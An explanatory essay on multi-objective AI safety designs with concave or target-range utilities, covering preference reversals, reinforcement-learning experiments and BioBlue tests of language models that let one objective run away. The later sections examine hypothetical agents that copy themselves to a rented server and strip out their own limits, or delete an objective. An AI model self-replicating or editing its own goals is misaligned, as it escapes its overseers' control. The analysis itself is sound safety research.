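### Telling these agents apart

Checking whether a language model's preferences are transitive wouldn't show which of these agents it resembles, since any agent that ranks its options by a score will pass. A more revealing test would ask for the same choice in different contexts. The agents would choose between (1,1) and (4,0) as follows:

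| Context | Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ | Minimum of realised totals | Minimum of expected totals, re-evaluated | Minimum of expected totals, resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other rewards | (4,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| Choosing a prize for heads before a fair toss, where tails brings (0,4) | (4,0) | (1,1) | (4,0) | (4,0) |
| The same toss has landed heads | (4,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (4,0) |
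| The agent has already received (0,4) | (4,0) | (4,0) | (4,0) | (4,0) |

Only the agent that re-evaluates changes its answer when the coin lands heads, so only that agent has a preference reversal that a trader could exploit. All three non-linear agents change their answer when they already have (0,4). This shows that past rewards matter to them, but not that they are inconsistent.

Even then, a model's answers might not match what it does when it acts as an agent and has something to lose. Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about whether people's inconsistent answers lead to real losses. One objected that subjects in Allais experiments only answer questions, and nobody offers them the trades that would turn their answers into losses. Another cited *The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which describes gamblers in Las Vegas who did lose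 money through inconsistent preferences. In a recorded interview, one of Lichtenstein's subjects refused to make his preferences consistent even after she explained how someone could use them to take his money.

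## Safety proposals that rely on concave or bounded objectives

Some AI safety researchers want agents to have non-linear preferences, because a weighted sum can reward an agent for pushing one objective to an extreme while the others collapse. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert suggest in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that each objective can act as a safety limit on the rest. For example, an agent that values human autonomy as well as happiness has a reason not to make people happy by locking them in a comfortable cage. But if these preferences also make the agent inconsistent, pressure to become consistent might make it less safe.

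### Diminishing returns and target ranges

The proposals use two main shapes of utility function. With diminishing returns, more of an objective is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert designed several functions of this kind, and the one they tested most is called SFELLA. It scores an amount x of one objective as

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & x\le 0\end{cases}$$

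and the agent adds up the scores of all its objectives. Losses count for far more than gains. It takes a gain of about 4.6 on one objective to make up for a loss of 1 on another, and a gain of about 194 million to make up for a loss of 3. The researchers call this "soft maximin" because the agent cares most about whichever objective is doing worst, without ignoring the others.

With a target range, too much is as bad as too little. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, takes this shape from homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep quantities such as body temperature near a set level. A simple version penalises the squared distance between each amount xᵢ and its target tᵢ, with weights wᵢ:

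$$u(\mathbf{x})=-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-t_i)^2$$

If both targets are 10 and both weights are 1, then (10,6) and (10,14) each score −16, while (8,12) scores −8. The agent prefers two deviations of 2 to one deviation of 4, and gains nothing by exceeding 10 on either objective. Pihlakas thinks target ranges suit final goals like those of living things, and diminishing returns suit resources with no natural limit, such as money.

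### The soft-maximin experiments

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert compared SFELLA with a weighted sum and with a thresholded agent, which secures a minimum level of safety before it considers performance. In one of their four test worlds, the agent has to deliver two bottles along a short corridor. If it carries both at once, it may drop and break one. The agent gets one reward for fast deliveries and a separate penalty for bottles on the floor. The researchers judged it by a hidden score, which deducted 50 for every bottle left on the floor.

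Over 100 trials of 5,000 episodes each, SFELLA made fewer mistakes than the thresholded agent while learning this task. In some trials, the thresholded agent stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. By the end of training, the two agents did equally well in this world and in two of the others. In the fourth, where the agent has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner, the thresholded agent did better.

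The researchers expected a smooth function to handle changes in reward scale better than a threshold. When they multiplied the safety rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, SFELLA beat the thresholded agent in 5 of 16 cases and lost in 2. The main advantage they found was therefore faster learning in some worlds, rather than safer behaviour after training.

Another experiment tested balance more directly. The agent moves between a food tile, which gives 0.1 food and uses up 0.09 drink per step, and a drink tile, which gives 0.02 drink and uses up 0.018 food. An equally weighted sum scores the food tile at 0.01 per step and the drink tile at 0.002, so the agent scores highest by staying on the food tile while drink runs down forever. The linear agent settled on one resource. The SFELLA agent alternated between them, as did an agent using MORE, an earlier function that scores each amount as −e⁻ˣ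 and so barely rewards large gains.

Agents using the two functions behaved differently when the researchers added a gold tile and raised its value to 1.6 per step. SFELLA collected close to 100 units of gold per 1,000 steps, while its food and drink scores averaged only about −2. MORE visited the gold tile in 40 of the last 5,000 steps. Both functions are concave, but a designer who chose MORE would get an agent that passes up large gains to avoid small losses.

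### Rewards, totals or estimates

In these experiments, the agent applies f to its learned estimates of future reward each time it chooses an action. Because these estimates are averages over possible futures and the agent re-evaluates them at every step, a trader can exploit it with the repeated coin tosses described earlier. After a toss yields (4,0) or (0,4), the agent would give up as much as 0.76 on each objective to toss again.

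Its preferences can also reverse because it ignores what it already has, like the forgetful agent. Before it receives (4,0), it plans to take (0,4) next rather than (1.5,1.5), but afterwards it prefers (1.5,1.5). The agents in the food and drink worlds had a record of past rewards in their state, but a record prevents this reversal only if the agent adds it to the estimates before applying f. The agents in the other worlds had no record, because the researchers found that adding one didn't improve performance.

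Averaging outcomes before applying f also removes much of the caution that f was meant to provide. A 1% risk of losing 10 units of some objective has an expected loss of 0.1, which f maps to about −0.1. If the agent instead applies f to each possible outcome and then averages, the same risk scores about −220.

The designer could apply f to each step's reward instead. The agent then maximises an ordinary sum, so it needs no record of past rewards and its preferences don't reverse. But it can't accept a temporary loss on one objective that it will soon recover. For example, rewards of (4,−3) and then (−3,4) add up to (1,1), which scores 1.39. Applying f to each step and adding the results gives about −35, so the agent would rather do nothing. Smith and colleagues list whether to transform rewards or estimates as an open question, and a reply below their essay describes transforming rewards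 as the more risk-averse option.

A reader of the essay asked whether this is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. It is if f acts on rewards or on realised totals, because a single reward can then represent the same objective, provided the agent keeps a record of past rewards where one is needed. This is not always possible when f acts on estimates, which is the case where preferences can reverse.

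### Teaching agents to stay within a range

Target ranges fit more easily into ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent can usually observe its current level. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves that when an agent is rewarded for reducing its distance from the target, maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising discounted distance over time. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that their method, which tracks a "stock" of past reward, can also solve such problems. Their guarantee for infinite-horizon discounted problems covers penalties proportional to the distance, but not squared ones.

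That an optimal policy exists doesn't mean a learning algorithm will find it. Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds in which an agent eats, drinks and collects coins. The environment penalises it at each step if its food or drink level is too low or too high, and the agent can observe both levels. The learning agents trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, while GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had one run per task. These are average scores on layouts the agents hadn't seen:

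| Task | Random actions | Deep Q-learning, simple network | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink within ranges, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

Deep Q-learning and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect when more food was always better, but did about as badly as an agent acting at random when they had to stop eating. Two other standard learning algorithms did no better on the target-range tasks. The handwritten rules show the tasks are easy for an agent that knows what to do, so the failures come from learning, not from inconsistent preferences.

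### Language models that stop balancing

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models only the numbers. It tested GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten runs of 100 steps per task. At each step the model received its full history, its current levels and a separate reward for each objective, and output the amounts to consume.

Both models largely succeeded at keeping a single level near its target. With two independent levels, they often began well but then let one grow far beyond its target. The model earns 1 for each unit it consumes and loses 10 for each unit of deviation once a level is more than 10 from its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15, 20, 25 and then 30 units of the second resource on successive steps, and it continued to the end with a few interruptions. On step 99 it consumed 325 units and was 10,984 above the target,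 a penalty of about 110,000 under the task's formula.

The task with diminishing returns starts with totals of 110 and 120, and the model divides up to ten more units between them at each step. Its reward at each step is the increase in the logarithm of each total, so the rewards add up to a score for the final totals. A penalty applies whenever the totals are far apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost equalised them by step 7, at 149 and 151. From step 11 it put everything into the first total, and it finished with 1,076 and 154. By the task's formulas, it earned about 250 for increasing the totals and lost more than 21,000 for the imbalance.

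Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that an explicit hint to balance the objectives helped considerably, but some runs still failed. They prefer reading individual logs to averaging, because failures start at different steps and runs that favour different objectives can cancel each other out. A count of failed runs would have avoided both problems, but they don't give one. Both models tested are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

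Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may have trained the models on linear combinations of objectives, which often favour maximising a single objective. This doesn't explain the failures well, because the rewards the models saw already included the penalties and the logarithms, so even a plain sum of them would have favoured balance. Another of their hypotheses, that models copy patterns in their own recent actions, fits better with consumption that rises by exactly five units at a time.

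They also propose training language models with concave utility functions, which would make balance the best strategy. They haven't tested this, and the grid-world results are a reason for caution, because the learning agents didn't find the balanced strategy even though the rewards already made it the best one.

The designs differ in what they require of the agent:

| Design | Where the non-linear function applies | Record of the past needed? | Can preferences reverse? |
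|---|---|---|---|
| SFELLA as tested | Learned estimates of future reward | Yes, to balance final totals | Yes |
| SFELLA on each reward | Each step | No | No |
| Diminishing returns in *BioBlue* | Realised running totals | Yes, but the prompt supplies it | No, if the agent adds up the rewards |
| Target ranges in *BioBlue* and the grid worlds | The current level at each step | Only the current level, which the agent sees | No, if the agent adds up the rewards |

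The condition in the last two rows matters for language models because *BioBlue* never combines the rewards into one score. The model has to combine them itself, and it may not do so the same way at every step.

### Building an unbounded helper

The best-known objection to bounded agents is that they may create unbounded ones. A reader of Pihlakas's work imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is "lazy" because every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it. It won't build a fortress around the bin to guard against tiny risks, but it could rent a server, copy its code there and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%, with almost no effort from the original.

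Making an agent consistent does not remove this incentive, because an agent that maximises expected utility has it too. A target range limits how many paperclips the agent wants, but not how certain it wants to be of having them. If missing the target lowers utility by 100, cutting the chance of a miss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 raises expected utility by about 0.01. The agent will do this if it can find a way whose other effects lower expected utility by less than that.

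Pihlakas agrees that this could happen and says homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for safety. He disputes that the helper would have no downside for the main agent. He argues that the main agent should be held responsible for whatever its helper does, and that a well-built agent has many objectives that a fortress would harm. In his view, protecting the paperclips should also have diminishing returns, so that at some point the agent turns to something else.

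These replies work only if the damage makes the agent do worse by its own objectives. The lazy agent avoids effort by having a copy do the work, so a designer would have to make the agent count a helper's effort and side effects as its own. Even then, the agent would not be penalized for harm to something the designer left out, or for harm that left an objective within its target range.

Pihlakas has planned a test in which the main agent can create either well-behaved helpers or runaway optimisers, and must learn to create only the former. This would show whether an agent can learn which helpers cause harm, but not what it does when an unbounded helper serves its objectives better, as in the paperclip example.

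Smith and colleagues also worry that an agent with conflicting objectives might delete one of them. Under SFELLA, an outcome of (10,−3) scores −16.7, but it would score 2.4 if the agent stopped counting the second objective. A common answer is to have the agent judge any change to its objectives by its current ones, under which the outcome still scores −16.7. Smith and colleagues regard the problem as unresolved.

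Target ranges also make an agent vulnerable to extortion. Pihlakas acknowledges that an adversary could manipulate it by pushing one of its levels far out of range. For instance, someone who could flood the agent with a resource could charge it to remove the excess, and the agent would pay even if its preferences never reversed.

### Whether consistency would cost the agent its caution

Training or self-modification could stop a SFELLA agent from paying for repeated coin tosses, but whether the agent stays cautious depends on how this happens. If it adopts fixed weights of ½, it can no longer be money-pumped, but it loses the caution its designers wanted. It will choose (10,−3) over (1,1) because the weighted sums are 3.5 and 1.

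If the agent instead applies f to realised totals and keeps a record, it becomes more cautious. Consider a fair toss between (10,−3) and (−3,10). The original agent prefers the toss to a sure (1,1) because it applies f to the average, (3.5,3.5), even though one objective is certain to suffer. An agent that scores realised totals refuses the toss, since either result scores −16.7. Designers who want to protect every objective therefore have a reason to make this change even if no trader ever tries to exploit the agent. Committing to a plan would also stop the repeated payments, but the original agent would still accept the first toss.

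Pressure to avoid losses doesn't determine which of these changes an agent makes. Fixed weights are the easiest to adopt, so a designer who wants to keep the caution should supply the record from the start. Agents that have target ranges and add up their penalties are already consistent. The threat to them comes from competition. Pihlakas concedes that AIs with unbounded goals try harder to gain power and so might come to dominate balanced ones.
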